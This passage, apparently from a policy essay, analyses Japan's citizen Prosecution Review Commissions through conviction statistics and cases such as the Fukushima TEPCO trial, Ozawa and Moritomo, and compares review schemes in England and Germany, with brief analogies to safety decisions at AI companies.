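| Akashi stampede | Former deputy chief of a police station | Negligence causing death and injury | Ended without a verdict on guilt because the time limit for charging had passed |
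| Fukuchiyama Line train derailment | Three former presidents of the railway company JR West | Negligence causing death and injury | All acquitted |
| Okinawa share sales | One person | Fraud involving unlisted shares | Acquitted |
| Rikuzankai affair | The politician Ichiro Ozawa | Breaking the political funding law | Acquitted |
| Collision near the Senkaku Islands | Captain of a Chinese fishing boat | Obstructing officials and related charges | Dismissed because he had returned to China and the court could not serve the indictment |
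| Assault in Tokushima | Mayor of a small town | Assaulting a female employee | Convicted; fined 9,000 yen |
| Kagoshima golf case | Golf course operator | Rape of an incapacitated 18-year-old student | Acquitted |
| Matsumoto judo class | Judo instructor | Negligence causing injury to a child | Convicted; one year in prison, suspended for three years |
| Fukushima nuclear accident | Three former executives of the power company TEPCO | Negligence causing death and injury | All acquitted at trial in 2019 |
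| Kokura online posts | One person | Defaming a company by linking it to a fatal road-rage case | Awaiting trial when Hirayama wrote in 2020 |

The data book records 16 binding decisions up to the end of 2025. Fourteen came before 2020 and cover the 13 defendants in the first nine cases, so one person is presumably counted twice. The Kokura decision came in 2020, and commissions made one more in 2023, which the data book doesn't identify.

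Another 50 suspects had a second review that ended without a binding decision. Until 2019, about half of second reviews led to a charge (14 of 27). Since then only two of 39 have, but 26 of the 37 that did not were in 2023 and probably belong to one large case. New members therefore sometimes reject what their predecessors wanted, as the law was meant to allow.

Five of the first nine cases involved officials, politicians or company executives, who made up nine of the 13 defendants. Fukurai had hoped that commissions would reach such people, and to that extent the reform worked. The two convictions were for lesser matters. In the mayor's case, the designated attorneys asked for a fine of 200,000 yen, and the court imposed a twentieth of that. Hirayama observes that the penalty was very small compared with what the trial cost.

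### Do the acquittals prove the panels wrong?

Courts convicted two of the first 13 defendants, or 15 per cent. By Hirayama's figures, Japanese courts convict 99.89 per cent of all defendants and about 97 per cent of those who deny the charge. Critics conclude that the commissions are reckless, and prosecutors conclude that they were right to drop the cases.

If each defendant had an even chance of conviction, independently of the others, the thirteen trials would have 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely combinations of verdicts. One of these has no convictions, 13 have one, and 78 have two, so the chance of two or fewer would be 92/8,192, or 1.1 per cent. This suggests that the typical defendant's chance of conviction was well below even.

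But the verdicts were not independent. The three railway presidents faced largely the same evidence, as did the three TEPCO executives, so the members of each group were likely to get the same verdict. If each case is counted once and has an even chance of conviction, the chance of two or fewer convictions in nine is 46/512, or 9 per cent. Even that figure is unfair to the commissions, because two of the nine cases ended before any court could decide guilt. For the other seven, the chance is 29/128, or 23 per cent. The record is compatible with an even chance of conviction, but also with a much lower one. If each of the seven cases had a 30 per cent chance, two or fewer convictions would occur about 65 per cent of the time.

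The record does show that commissions were not choosing cases as strong as those prosecutors take to court. They could hardly have done so, because the strongest cases never reach a commission; prosecutors take the near-certain ones to court themselves. When a commission objects, prosecutors can charge the returned cases they now think they can win, as they did with the 34 recipients of Kawai's money. Mandatory prosecutions come only from cases that prosecutors have declined twice. Even if reviewers judged perfectly, many of these prosecutions would fail, and the cases prosecutors won after an objection would be counted in the prosecutors' statistics instead.

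Hirayama therefore thinks that prosecutors can claim vindication whatever happens. They can say their decisions not to charge were right if few people apply for review, if many apply but commissions rarely override the decisions, or if commissions override them often and the courts acquit. This argument is weak because it works equally well for every likely result.

The commissions also seem to use a lower standard for charging than prosecutors do, closer to what the legal scholar Ryuichi Hirano called *assari kiso*, roughly "charging without fuss". This approach leaves more of the decision to the trial and treats acquittal as a normal result. Hiroshi Nakajima, another legal scholar, shares Goodman's worry about what a trial does to a defendant and argues that the bar for charging should stay high.

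Nakajima's objection is the better case against the commissions because it depends on how likely a conviction must be before it is fair to put someone through a trial, not on the number of acquittals. If the threshold is 60 per cent, the record counts mildly against the commissions, because seven cases that each met it would have had only a 10 per cent chance of producing so few convictions. If the threshold is 30 per cent, the commissions have done nothing wrong.

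The conviction rate may also understate how good the cases were. Designated attorneys depend on prosecutors for any further investigation, and the rules are unclear about how much help prosecutors must give. The attorneys' pay is capped, although a famous case can require an enormous amount of work. In 2016 the Japan Federation of Bar Associations asked the government to remove the cap. The Akashi case failed because of delay. A commission first called for charges in 2004, but commissions could not compel them until 2009.

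### Prosecutors who expect a review

A commission might change decisions it never reviews. A prosecutor who knows that a grieving family will apply for review has a reason to charge, or at least to investigate properly. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* states confidently that this happens in some cases, but says nobody can measure how often.

Prosecutors charged 57.6 per cent of suspects in 2000 and 38.2 per cent in 2016, according to Johnson and Vanoverbeke (2020), in *The Limits of Change in Japanese Criminal Justice*. A large effect should have raised this share. Nearly three-quarters of the fall came by 2006, before commissions had binding power, but the share kept falling after 2009, when it was 43.9 per cent.

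Johnson and Vanoverbeke blame much of prosecutors' caution on the lay judge system, which puts citizens beside professional judges in trials for serious crimes. Prosecutors feared that citizens would be harder to convince. They charged 57.0 per cent of homicide cases in 2006 and only 28.2 per cent in 2017. Senior prosecutors reply that charge rates were falling before lay judge trials began in 2009. Johnson and Vanoverbeke answer that mock trials started soon after the law passed in 2004. That timing fits the fall in homicide charges but not the fall in the overall charge rate, which had been under way since 2000, and lay judges hear fewer than 2 per cent of criminal trials.

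The overall rate fell between 2000 and 2006 because the number of people prosecutors declined to charge more than doubled, while the number they charged rose from 86,897 to 110,298. After 2006 the rate fell because the number they charged dropped by a third. Neither change has any obvious connection with the commissions.

The falling rate therefore makes a large deterrent effect unlikely, but a small one could easily go unnoticed. Prosecutors decided not to charge 123,591 people in 2010, and commissions received 2,304 cases that year. If fear of review had led prosecutors to charge several hundred more people, the rate would have changed by a fraction of a percentage point. A better test would compare offences whose victims often apply to commissions, such as fraud and forgery, with offences that have no victim to complain, such as drug possession.

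Johnson and Vanoverbeke report that trials that began with a commission's objection have ended in acquittal more often since the reform. They think this suggests that prosecutors sometimes take weaker cases to court to avoid an override. The increase is good evidence of this only if the count excludes mandatory prosecutions, in which designated attorneys, not prosecutors, made the charge.

Fear of review could also lead prosecutors to disguise their reasons for not charging someone. Between 2002 and 2020, commissions returned the cases of 115 suspects whom prosecutors had not charged for the stated reason that there was "no suspicion" against them at all, and prosecutors charged none of them. Johnson and Vanoverbeke worry that this record tempts prosecutors to put awkward cases in that category. There is no sign of this in the yearly numbers, which peaked at 20 in 2013 and then fell. However,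 they cover only returned cases, and a successfully disguised case would not be returned.

### How much has changed?

Johnson and Hirayama (2019), in *Japan's Reformed Prosecution Review Commission*, concluded that the reform had changed little about how prosecutors normally work. Johnson and Vanoverbeke are harsher, calling the commissions almost "all hat and no cattle". They point out that few people apply, that applications didn't increase after the reform, and that commissions seldom recommend a charge. They also criticize individual decisions. The journalist Shiori Itō accused a well-known television reporter of rape, and a Tokyo commission upheld the decision not to charge him. In December 2019 a civil court believed her and awarded her 3.3 million yen. A civil claim needs less proof than a criminal conviction, so the ruling doesn't show that the commission was wrong, but it does show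 that the evidence deserved a serious look.

A year later, Johnson and Hirayama gave some arguments against their own verdict in *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, written with Fukurai. They warned against understating the commissions' influence, because prosecutors change their minds fairly often in returned cases and mandatory prosecutions have reached powerful people. They added that commissions make prosecutors' decisions more legitimate by endorsing most of them. That added legitimacy is a benefit only if the commissions examine decisions closely enough to notice bad ones.

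Some evidence suggests that the commissions do examine cases individually. In the Kawai case, prosecutors had treated 100 people alike, but the commission sorted them into three groups by what each had done. In June 2026, a Kobe commission considered two allegations against Takashi Tachibana, the head of a small political group. It sent the intimidation allegation back to prosecutors but accepted their decision on the defamation allegation, according to Jiji Press' *Decision Not to Indict Anti-NHK Group Head Found Inappropriate*.

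Johnson and Hirayama are still right about ordinary cases. Prosecutors now charge a smaller share of suspects whose cases the commissions return than they did before the reform, and commissions used their power to override prosecutors only twice from 2020 to 2025. But their assessment predates the Kawai case, in which one finding led to charges against more people than all the mandatory prosecutions combined. The reform seems to matter most when a commission objects strongly to a high-profile decision that prosecutors can still reverse without much loss.

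Outsiders can't tell how carefully commissions examine the thousands of decisions they uphold. Itō called the commission a "black box" because it would not tell her what evidence it had considered or how the members had discussed it. Hirayama proposes keeping the deliberations secret but having commissions tell applicants what evidence they examined and how they reached the result. She also suggests that the legal adviser hold a press conference after a finding. In 2018, however, commissions appointed an adviser for only 43 of the 2,329 suspects whose first reviews they completed, so most cases would have no press conference.

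## Case reports: the Fukushima trial, Ozawa and the Moritomo affair

Among the mandatory prosecutions, the Fukushima case most resembles a safety decision inside an AI company. Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could flood one of its nuclear plants. A senior manager put the protective work on hold and asked for more research, and the plant kept running. Less than three years later, a tsunami about as high as they had calculated disabled the plant's cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

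### The warning and the decision to wait

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood about 10 metres above sea level, behind a 5.7-metre sea wall. Its turbine buildings housed emergency power equipment. According to the charge summarised by the Tokyo High Court (2023), if water entered these buildings, the plant could lose its power and then its cooling, and damage to the reactor cores could cause an explosion.

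In July 2002 the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion estimated a 20 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years in a stretch of the Japan Trench that included the sea off Fukushima. TEPCO disregarded the forecast, according to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, on the grounds that it had no model of where the waves would start. In 2006 regulators told nuclear operators to check their plants against new guidelines. A plant had to withstand any tsunami that was "appropriate to expect" during its working life, even a very rare one, but the guidelines didn't say how high a tsunami to expect.

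The next year an earthquake shut down another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which made up a fifth of the company's generating capacity. TEPCO made its first loss in 28 years, and a new president began cutting costs.

In March 2008 TEPCO tentatively calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit Fukushima Daiichi. According to the Supreme Court of Japan, staff reported the figure in June to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. In July he put their plan for countermeasures on hold and asked an academic society to study the question.

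Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the victims, thinks this was a way to buy time. In *福島原発事故刑事裁判の被害者意見陳述を終えて* (2019), an account of the trial, he writes that management meetings in February and March 2008 had already approved using the 2002 forecast. Kaido is an advocate, and his reading of Muto's motive is only one possibility. Experts disagreed about the forecast, and asking for another opinion was reasonable, but leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime is much harder to defend. In slides from the same month, Kaido points out that another nuclear plant, Tokai No. 2, had taken precautions based on the same forecast. TEPCO gave its own calculation to the regulator only four days before the disaster.

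If the risk was constant, the forecast of a 20 per cent chance over 30 years implies a chance of about 2 per cent over the 31 months between Muto's decision and the earthquake. A court later put the damage to TEPCO at about 13 trillion yen. By this rough calculation, any protection that cost less than about 250 billion yen was worth buying for those 31 months alone, provided it worked and the forecast earthquake would have flooded the plant. If only one such earthquake in four would have flooded it, the limit falls to about 60 billion yen. Moving the emergency generators uphill would probably have cost less than that, though shutting the plant for years might well have cost more.

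TEPCO had a reason to calculate the costs differently. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* quotes the law professor J. Mark Ramseyer, who argued in 2012 that limited liability made it profitable to build reactors that couldn't survive expected earthquakes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so everyone else pays for any damage from a meltdown beyond that amount.

### How the case reached court

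In June 2012, 1,324 Fukushima residents filed a criminal complaint against 33 TEPCO executives and government officials. Local prosecutors kept the case for 15 months, then transferred it to Tokyo on 9 September 2013. Within hours, the Tokyo prosecutors announced that they would charge nobody because they saw little chance of a conviction. Tokyo had just won the right to host the Olympics, which dominated the news.

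The transfer meant that any review would go to citizens of Tokyo, 150 miles from the plant, instead of people who lived near it. Prosecutors said they moved the case because the executives lived in Tokyo, because earlier TEPCO cases had been moved there in 2003, and because one office would decide more consistently. Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama think the real reason was that senior prosecutors wanted to keep Fukushima's citizens out of the case. They also point out that investigators never used search warrants or made arrests, supposedly because TEPCO was cooperating.

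This evidence is circumstantial, and Kaido himself says that prosecutors began by investigating with a view to bringing charges. They may have changed their minds because the case looked weak. But the failure to search TEPCO's offices matters whatever the motive, because a commission works mainly from the file that investigators compile, and TEPCO had largely chosen what went into this one while under suspicion itself.

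Despite the transfer, the decision not to prosecute didn't stand. The complainants asked for a review of six executives, and in July 2014 a Tokyo commission found "indictment proper" for three of them: Muto, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro. Prosecutors refused again in January 2015. In a petition to the commission, *東京電力役員の強制起訴を求める上申書* (2015), the complainants' lawyers called the prosecutors' reasoning fatalistic because it excused TEPCO for doing nothing on the theory that nothing would have worked. In July 2015 the same commission, which by then had new members, voted for charges a second time. The newspaper Sankei Shimbun complained that the members were assuming a society with no risk at all.

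The court appointed five designated attorneys. In February 2016 they charged the three men with professional negligence over the deaths of 44 patients during and after the evacuation and injuries to 13 people at the plant. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

### Three grounds for acquittal

The trial opened in June 2017 and took 38 sessions. The designated attorneys produced emails and memos in which staff had told executives about the risk and suggested countermeasures, and argued that the executives had put cost before safety. The defence replied that the 2002 forecast was unreliable and that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, among others, had disagreed with it. On 19 September 2019 three professional judges acquitted all the defendants.

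The judges' first ground was that the forecast lacked a concrete foundation and was therefore open to doubt. They accepted that the executives had known a huge tsunami was possible. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* responds that very large tsunamis had struck the north-east coast in 869, 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933, so the only real uncertainty was when the next would come. This is a good argument for taking precautions but a weaker one for prison, because the law required the executives to have foreseen a tsunami that would flood this plant, and the worst earlier waves had not all struck the same part of the coast.

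Second, the judges held that the executives had no duty to shut the plant down until the protective work was finished. Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama call this a non sequitur, because a shutdown was only one way to prevent the disaster. TEPCO could have moved the emergency power supply to higher ground, put it in a watertight bunker or protected the seawater pumps. The court considered a shutdown partly because the defendants were charged with carelessly continuing to run the plant without protection. The judges could also doubt whether a big sea wall would have been ready by March 2011. But that doubt hardly applies to the cheaper measures, and on those the critics' argument is much stronger than the court's.

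The third ground was that the law at the time did not require absolute safety. The court said it would be impossible to run a nuclear plant if operators had to anticipate every possible tsunami. Critics replied that Japanese courts hold ordinary drivers to a stricter standard. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because a driver who hits a pedestrian could usually have seen the danger in time to brake.

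The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the courts dismissed his case. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the final appeal. Newsday reported that the court agreed the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough for TEPCO's officials to have predicted such a tsunami. The designated attorneys did not contest the decision, according to The Japan Times, and the acquittals became final on 11 March.

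Masahide Maeda, a criminal law professor, wrote in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025) that this result was to be expected from earlier Japanese decisions on negligence. Judges disagreed about the forecast, however. In a dissent quoted by Chuo University (2024), from a separate case about compensation for evacuees, Supreme Court judge Mamoru Miura argued that the forecast had made it possible to recognise, more than eight years before the accident, that the plant fell short of the legal technical standards.

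Citizens forced this case into court, but professional judges alone decided it, because lay judges sit only in trials for more serious crimes. The journalist Masahiro Takeda believes a panel that included lay judges would have convicted. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* rightly questions this, since a conviction would still have needed the vote of at least one professional judge.

### Did the acquittals vindicate the prosecutors?

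After the 2019 verdict, prosecutors said that the court had agreed with them and that the designated attorneys had failed to prove their case. They were right that a conviction was unlikely, and two higher courts have since upheld the verdict.

However, a prosecutor can correctly predict an acquittal and still be wrong to drop the case. Maeda, who does not dispute the verdict, described the case in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (2023) as borderline for criminal liability, partly because prosecutors had declined to bring charges despite the scale of the harm. That reason is a little circular. Still, a second opinion is most useful in borderline cases.

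Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama argue that the trial was worth having even though the prosecution lost. In April 2012 TEPCO had told the public that the tsunami "far exceeded all previously held expectations and knowledge". The emails and testimony showed that its own staff had calculated a wave of that height and proposed ways to deal with it. The trial also gave lawyers evidence for civil claims. Kaido's 2022 slides list seven civil judgments that, he says, blamed TEPCO on the same evidence. He may be overstating the trial's part, since the first judgment on his list came in October 2017, little more than three months after the trial began.

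An investigation commission appointed by the Japanese parliament had already concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and preventable. The trial added detail about who had known what, and when.

The trial benefited the public by exposing the facts, but that is a poor reason to prosecute somebody. Three men spent years as criminal defendants, and the public could have had the same documents without that. The commission had no power to order their publication. It could only put people on trial or criticise the decision not to charge them. An order to disclose would have been a much better remedy for TEPCO's silence.

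### The shareholders' suit

A group of TEPCO's shareholders also sued five former executives, including the three criminal defendants, to make them compensate the company for the cost of the accident. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* explains that such suits are rare in Japan because plaintiffs there, unlike those in the United States, cannot make a company hand over its documents. The shareholders were able to sue because so many facts about the disaster were already public.

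In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives to pay about 13 trillion yen, or $90 billion. It found the 2002 forecast scientifically credible and the tsunami foreseeable. This did not strictly contradict the acquittals, because the standard of proof is lower in civil cases, but the two courts took different views of the same forecast.

In June 2025, less than three years after the shareholders' victory, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the awards, rejected the shareholders' enlarged claim for 23.4 trillion yen and ordered them to pay the costs. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, the presiding judge said that the forecast had not given managers a sufficient basis for protecting the plant against such a huge tsunami. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute says that the lower court treated the forecast as a credible warning,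 while the High Court treated it as one opinion among many.

The reversal helps the executives more than the acquittals did, because they won even under the civil standard, which is easier for plaintiffs to meet. It also sets a worrying rule, because if managers may ignore a warning whenever experts disagree about it, they will rarely have to act on warnings about new or unusual dangers. The same concern applies to AI, where experts disagree at least as much as seismologists do.

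These courts had to decide whether to punish three people or make them pay far more than they could afford, and judges understandably want strong evidence before doing either. None of the courts had to decide whether TEPCO should have spent some money on waterproofing in 2008. A reviewer who only had to decide whether that work should go ahead could have acted on much weaker evidence, and could have done so before the tsunami.

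### Ozawa and the false report

A commission that depends on prosecutors for its evidence can also go wrong when they give it false information. Ichiro Ozawa, one of Japan's most powerful politicians, had led the Democratic Party of Japan, which won power in 2009. In January 2010 Tokyo prosecutors arrested former secretaries of his over false reports of political funds used to buy land. They charged the secretaries but not Ozawa, for lack of evidence that he had conspired with them. A citizens' group applied for a review, and in April a commission found "indictment proper". Prosecutors questioned the suspects again and, in May, again declined to charge Ozawa.

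One of the people they questioned was Tomohiro Ishikawa, a former secretary who had become a member of parliament. A prosecutor's report of the interview gave Ishikawa's reason for standing by his earlier statement that Ozawa had approved the false accounts. In it, Ishikawa recalled a prosecutor telling him that voters had chosen him as their representative, not as Ozawa's secretary, and that lying would betray them. This made his statement against Ozawa look like a matter of conscience. But Ishikawa had secretly recorded the interview, and the recording contained no such exchange. The prosecutor later said that he had confused it with earlier conversations.

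The report was in the material that prosecutors gave the commission for its second review. The commission again voted for a charge and made its decision public in October 2010. Oda dates the indictment by the designated attorneys to 31 January 2011.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted Ozawa on 26 April 2012. It found that he had approved the way his staff reported the money, but that he might not have realised it was illegal. The judges strongly criticised the false report but refused to throw out the indictment, reasoning that the commission's decision was valid even if bad evidence had influenced it. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittal in November, and the designated attorneys did not appeal further.

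The Japan Times (2012) quoted a legal journalist who suspected that prosecutors had manoeuvred the commission into charging Ozawa because they had failed to do it themselves. The commission would then have taken the blame for an acquittal. Nobody has proved this. The false report is a serious problem even if prosecutors had no such plan, because the commission's members had little chance of discovering the error. They could have called Ishikawa as a witness, but they had no particular reason to doubt an official record of what he had said.

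Nobody knows whether the report changed the result. The first panel had voted for a charge before the interview took place, so the second might have done so without the report. Only the second panel's members could say how much weight they gave it, and the law forbids them to disclose this.

Goodman writes that the indictment also caused turmoil in the governing party. Ozawa's lawyers found the problem once they could examine the evidence for trial, but by then he was already a defendant. A simple, partial remedy would be to give commissions recordings of important interviews as well as the prosecutor's account of them, and to give the suspect's lawyer a chance to point out mistakes in the file.

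Another commission later reviewed the decision not to charge the prosecutor who wrote the report. In 2013 it returned a finding of "non-indictment improper", the weaker of the two findings a commission can make against a decision not to charge. Prosecutors looked at the case again and dropped it.

### Moritomo and the missing eighth vote

The same thing happened in the Moritomo affair. In 2016 the Finance Ministry sold land in Osaka Prefecture to Moritomo Gakuen, a private school operator, for about 800 million yen less than its appraised value. Officials explained the discount as the cost of removing buried waste. The wife of Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, had agreed to be honorary principal of the school planned for the site. After the sale became a scandal in 2017, ministry officials altered 14 documents about it, removing references to her among other changes. Toshio Akagi, a local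 official whose superiors had made him take part in the alterations, killed himself in March 2018.

Two months later, Osaka prosecutors decided not to charge any of 38 people over the sale and the altered documents. In March 2019 a commission found "non-indictment improper" for ten of them, including Nobuhisa Sagawa, who had headed the ministry bureau responsible. The commission strongly condemned the alterations but didn't find "indictment proper" for anyone, so its decision could not lead to an override. Prosecutors again declined to charge the ten that August, which ended the criminal case.

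The commission may have stopped there because seven members wanted to charge Sagawa and could not find an eighth. One more vote would then have brought a former senior official closer to trial. Or all 11 may have thought that the investigation had been poor and wanted to see more evidence first, in which case they may never have meant to call for a charge. The published finding would look much the same in either case, because commissions keep their votes secret.

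The members may also have misjudged what prosecutors would do. Asking for a better investigation leaves the decision with an office that has already refused to bring charges once, even if it sounds like the moderate choice. The Kobe commission made the same choice over the intimidation allegation against Takashi Tachibana. Jiji Press reported that prosecutors would reinvestigate, but if they refuse again, the commission cannot force a charge.

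In the Moritomo affair, the public waited years to see the kind of evidence prosecutors had held. Akagi's widow, Masako, sued after the ministry refused even to confirm that it had the documents it had given to prosecutors. The Osaka High Court ruled for her in January 2025, and the ministry began releasing the documents that April.

Shiori Itō learned still less from the commission that rejected her complaint in September 2017. It stated briefly that it had found no reason to overturn the prosecutors' decision. The civil courts examined the evidence in detail and found in her favour, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand in 2022. The commission may have had a good reason for its decision, such as the higher standard of proof in a criminal trial, but if so, it could have given that reason in one sentence without revealing anyone's vote.

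### The cost of being acquitted

Secrecy hurts complainants most when a commission does nothing, but a commission that overrides prosecutors may harm defendants unfairly. The TEPCO executives were defendants for nine years, and Katsumata died before the case ended. The three former presidents of JR West, whom a commission put on trial over the Fukuchiyama Line derailment, waited about seven years for a final acquittal.

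In the JR West case, prosecutors had themselves charged the executive responsible for train safety, and a court acquitted him in January 2012 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, *Examining the Committee for the Inquest of Prosecution*, 2012). The trial of the three presidents nevertheless continued until the same court acquitted them in 2013. Goodman objected to trying a man for negligence after a court had cleared the professionals he relied on. The objection is fair, although a president can be careless about safety in ways that a safety manager is not.

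A less famous defendant may suffer more. The head of an investment company had no political party or large company behind him when police in Okinawa arrested him on suspicion of cheating three people out of 48 million yen. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, but a commission put him on trial. In March 2012 the court acquitted him because it found no evidence of a crime.

The TEPCO decision revived the debate over what to do about mandatory indictment. *Mandatory Indictment System*, an April 2025 editorial in The Japan News, the Yomiuri Shimbun's English-language paper, said that calls for a review were growing. It pointed to the long periods defendants spend in an unstable position and the many cases that end in acquittal. It suggested that the government study past cases and consider narrowing the range of cases open to mandatory prosecution.

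The first reason is stronger than the second. Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama had already answered the complaint about acquittals in 2020, arguing that a loss in court, even a predictable one, does not make it wrong to bring a case. People who lost relatives would add that a narrower system might exclude them. The leader of the Fukushima complainants called the Supreme Court's decision "cold blooded", but without the commission the complainants would not have had a criminal trial.

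The government could narrow the system by excluding cases that prosecutors dropped for lack of evidence, so that commissions could override only decisions to be lenient. That would have spared Ozawa and the Okinawa businessman, and commissions could still have demanded charges against the politicians who took Kawai's cash. But prosecutors could then easily avoid an override by saying that the evidence was insufficient. Excluding accidents would be worse, because some of the cases that most need an outsider's attention are those where a company's managers ignored a warning.

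Other proposals would change who decides. Oda wanted a new body to supervise prosecutors and hear complaints about them. That body, or Goodman's panel of legal experts, might stop a hopeless case. Neither would much help a defendant if the case against them was strong enough to go to trial and then lasted a decade.

To address that problem, the government should look at appeals. Designated attorneys appealed the acquittals in the TEPCO, JR West and Ozawa cases, but no verdict changed. In the TEPCO case, five and a half of the nine years came after the first acquittal. Banning such appeals would occasionally let a wrong acquittal stand, but commissions could still send any case to trial. With a ban, the TEPCO case would have ended in September 2019, when Katsumata was still alive.

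## Other ways to challenge a prosecutor's or regulator's inaction

Japan is unusual in letting citizens chosen by lot make the final decision on whether to prosecute. A victim who objects when prosecutors drop a case can ask for a review by a second prosecutor in England and Wales, or by a judge in Germany. South Korea's prosecutors took advice from committees of outsiders. In the United States, anyone can petition the nuclear regulator to act against a power plant, but courts seldom review a refusal.

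### A second prosecutor in England and Wales

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, launched the Victims' Right to Review in 2013. Victims can use it to challenge certain decisions to stop a case or not to start one. They don't have to give a reason, as the solicitor general, Ellie Reeves, explained in *Crime* (2025), a written answer to parliament.

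A manager in the local office checks the decision first. The case can then go to the Appeals and Review Unit, a national team of experienced lawyers who examine the evidence afresh. They restart the prosecution if they think the original decision was wrong and that public confidence in the justice system requires a trial.

In the year to March 2023, victims made 1,655 requests for review, and reviewers found that 284 of the decisions (17 per cent) were wrong, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Victims' Right to Review Data 2022-2023*. Local managers found 204 of these errors and the national unit found the other 80. For sexual offences, reviewers found that 64 of 312 decisions (21 per cent) were wrong.

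The number of requests has hardly changed since the scheme's early days, but slightly more of them succeed. In 2014–15, 210 of 1,674 requests succeeded, or 13 per cent, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Victims Right to Review* data. In 2021–22, 243 of 1,698 succeeded, or 14 per cent, according to its *Victims Right to Review Outcomes*. Prosecutors may be making more mistakes, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

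The CPS also reports the errors as a share of all the decisions that victims could have challenged. It gives 1.03 per cent for 2022–23, though its own counts (284 of 29,543) give 0.96 per cent. The share was 0.33 per cent the year before, and most of the increase comes from a new way of counting eligible decisions, which cut their number by more than half.

Victims challenged about one in 18 eligible decisions. If just 1 per cent of the 27,888 decisions they did not challenge were wrong, the scheme missed about as many errors as it found. The true share could be lower, because victims presumably challenge the decisions that look worst, or higher, because some victims are too exhausted to challenge a decision. The CPS could estimate the share by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

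The Crown Prosecution Service's *Information for cases managed by the CPS London South Area*, a response to a request for information, gives more recent figures for one area. It reported errors in 22 of 117 resolved requests in 2022, 24 of 111 in 2023 and 43 of 135 (32 per cent) in 2024. The area may not be typical of the country.

A victim can win a review and still not get a trial. If prosecutors have already told a court that they will offer no evidence, the court acquits the defendant, and the law doesn't let prosecutors start again. They also can't start a case for a minor offence once the time limit for charging has passed. In these cases the victim gets only an explanation and an apology.

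In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) began a pilot to deal with this problem in rape cases. Prosecutors now warn the victim before they offer no evidence, and she can ask for a second opinion while the case can still continue. The CPS's *Rape victims to get opportunity for case review before prosecution is stopped* reported the results in July 2026. Of 28 victims who received the offer, 14 asked for a review. The second prosecutor agreed with the first in 12 cases and disagreed in two, which are now awaiting trial. The CPS extended the pilot to all of England and Wales that month.

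Fourteen reviews are too few to establish a success rate, but the change is plainly an improvement, because a review is much more useful before a decision becomes irreversible. Some decisions by AI companies are just as irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't recall the copies others have downloaded, so a review of that decision would have to happen before publication.

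The reviewing prosecutor works for the same service as the first and applies the same test. She can catch a colleague's mistake, but she is in no position to object that the service as a whole is too cautious about a certain kind of case, so a victim with that complaint needs a review by someone outside the service.

### A judge in Germany

German prosecutors must bring a charge when the evidence makes a conviction more likely than an acquittal. If they close a case for lack of evidence, the victim can try to force a charge through the *Klageerzwingungsverfahren*, or procedure to compel prosecution. The victim must first complain to a more senior prosecutor and, if that fails, can apply to a higher regional court, whose judges can order the prosecutors to bring the charge.

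Applications to the court rarely succeed. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2020), the German parliament's research service, reported between 2,391 and 3,324 applications a year from 2005 to 2019, including requests for legal aid. It cited a legal commentary that puts the success rate below 1 per cent, which would mean at most about 33 successes in the busiest year. The report gives no official national count of successes, but it cites studies of individual states that also suggest a low success rate. Victims reportedly do better at the earlier stage, when they complain to the senior prosecutor.

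Rath writes in the lecture notes *Zum Klageerzwingungsverfahren* that 90 per cent of applications are inadmissible, mostly because they don't meet the formal requirements, so they fail before a judge considers the evidence. If both figures are right, judges could be granting up to a tenth of the applications they consider on the merits. The procedure's main weakness may then be its formal requirements rather than judges' reluctance to grant applications.

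Germany's constitutional court has criticised this strictness. In September 2024 it ruled that the higher regional court in Stuttgart had violated a woman's right to effective legal protection by demanding too much detail in her application (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024). It sent the case back to Stuttgart, nearly four years after prosecutors had turned her down.

The rules also exclude many cases. According to a University of Würzburg (2025) guide, a victim can't use the procedure for offences he could prosecute privately, or when prosecutors have used their discretion to drop a case, for example because it is minor. This is the reverse of limiting Japan's commissions to decisions to be lenient, and it creates the opposite temptation. A German prosecutor who wants to keep a case away from the judges can call it trivial instead of calling the evidence weak. Some of these discretionary decisions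 need a court's consent, which limits this risk.

Judges who review a decision not to prosecute can order further investigation instead of a charge. In a 2018 case in Brandenburg, people had accused police officers of offences during a possibly unlawful identity check or detention, and prosecutors had closed the case after little or no investigation. The higher regional court ordered the prosecutors to investigate, which was sensible because nobody could yet say whether the evidence justified a trial. A Japanese commission can ask for more investigation but can't require it.

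Victims can't use even a strong right of appeal if they don't know there is a decision to appeal. The research service describes a German prosecutor who closed cases he knew he should have pursued, to avoid having to report on them, and didn't tell the complainants. In one case that was ready for trial, he recorded a reason he knew to be false. A court convicted him of perverting the course of justice. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that the conviction could stand where he had let the time limit for prosecution expire, but not where he had only caused a delay.

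Defenders of the German procedure argue that its existence alone makes prosecutors more careful. That is plausible, but a procedure that succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time can't be much of a threat, and the same claim about Japan's commissions has proved very hard to test.

### Advice from outsiders in South Korea

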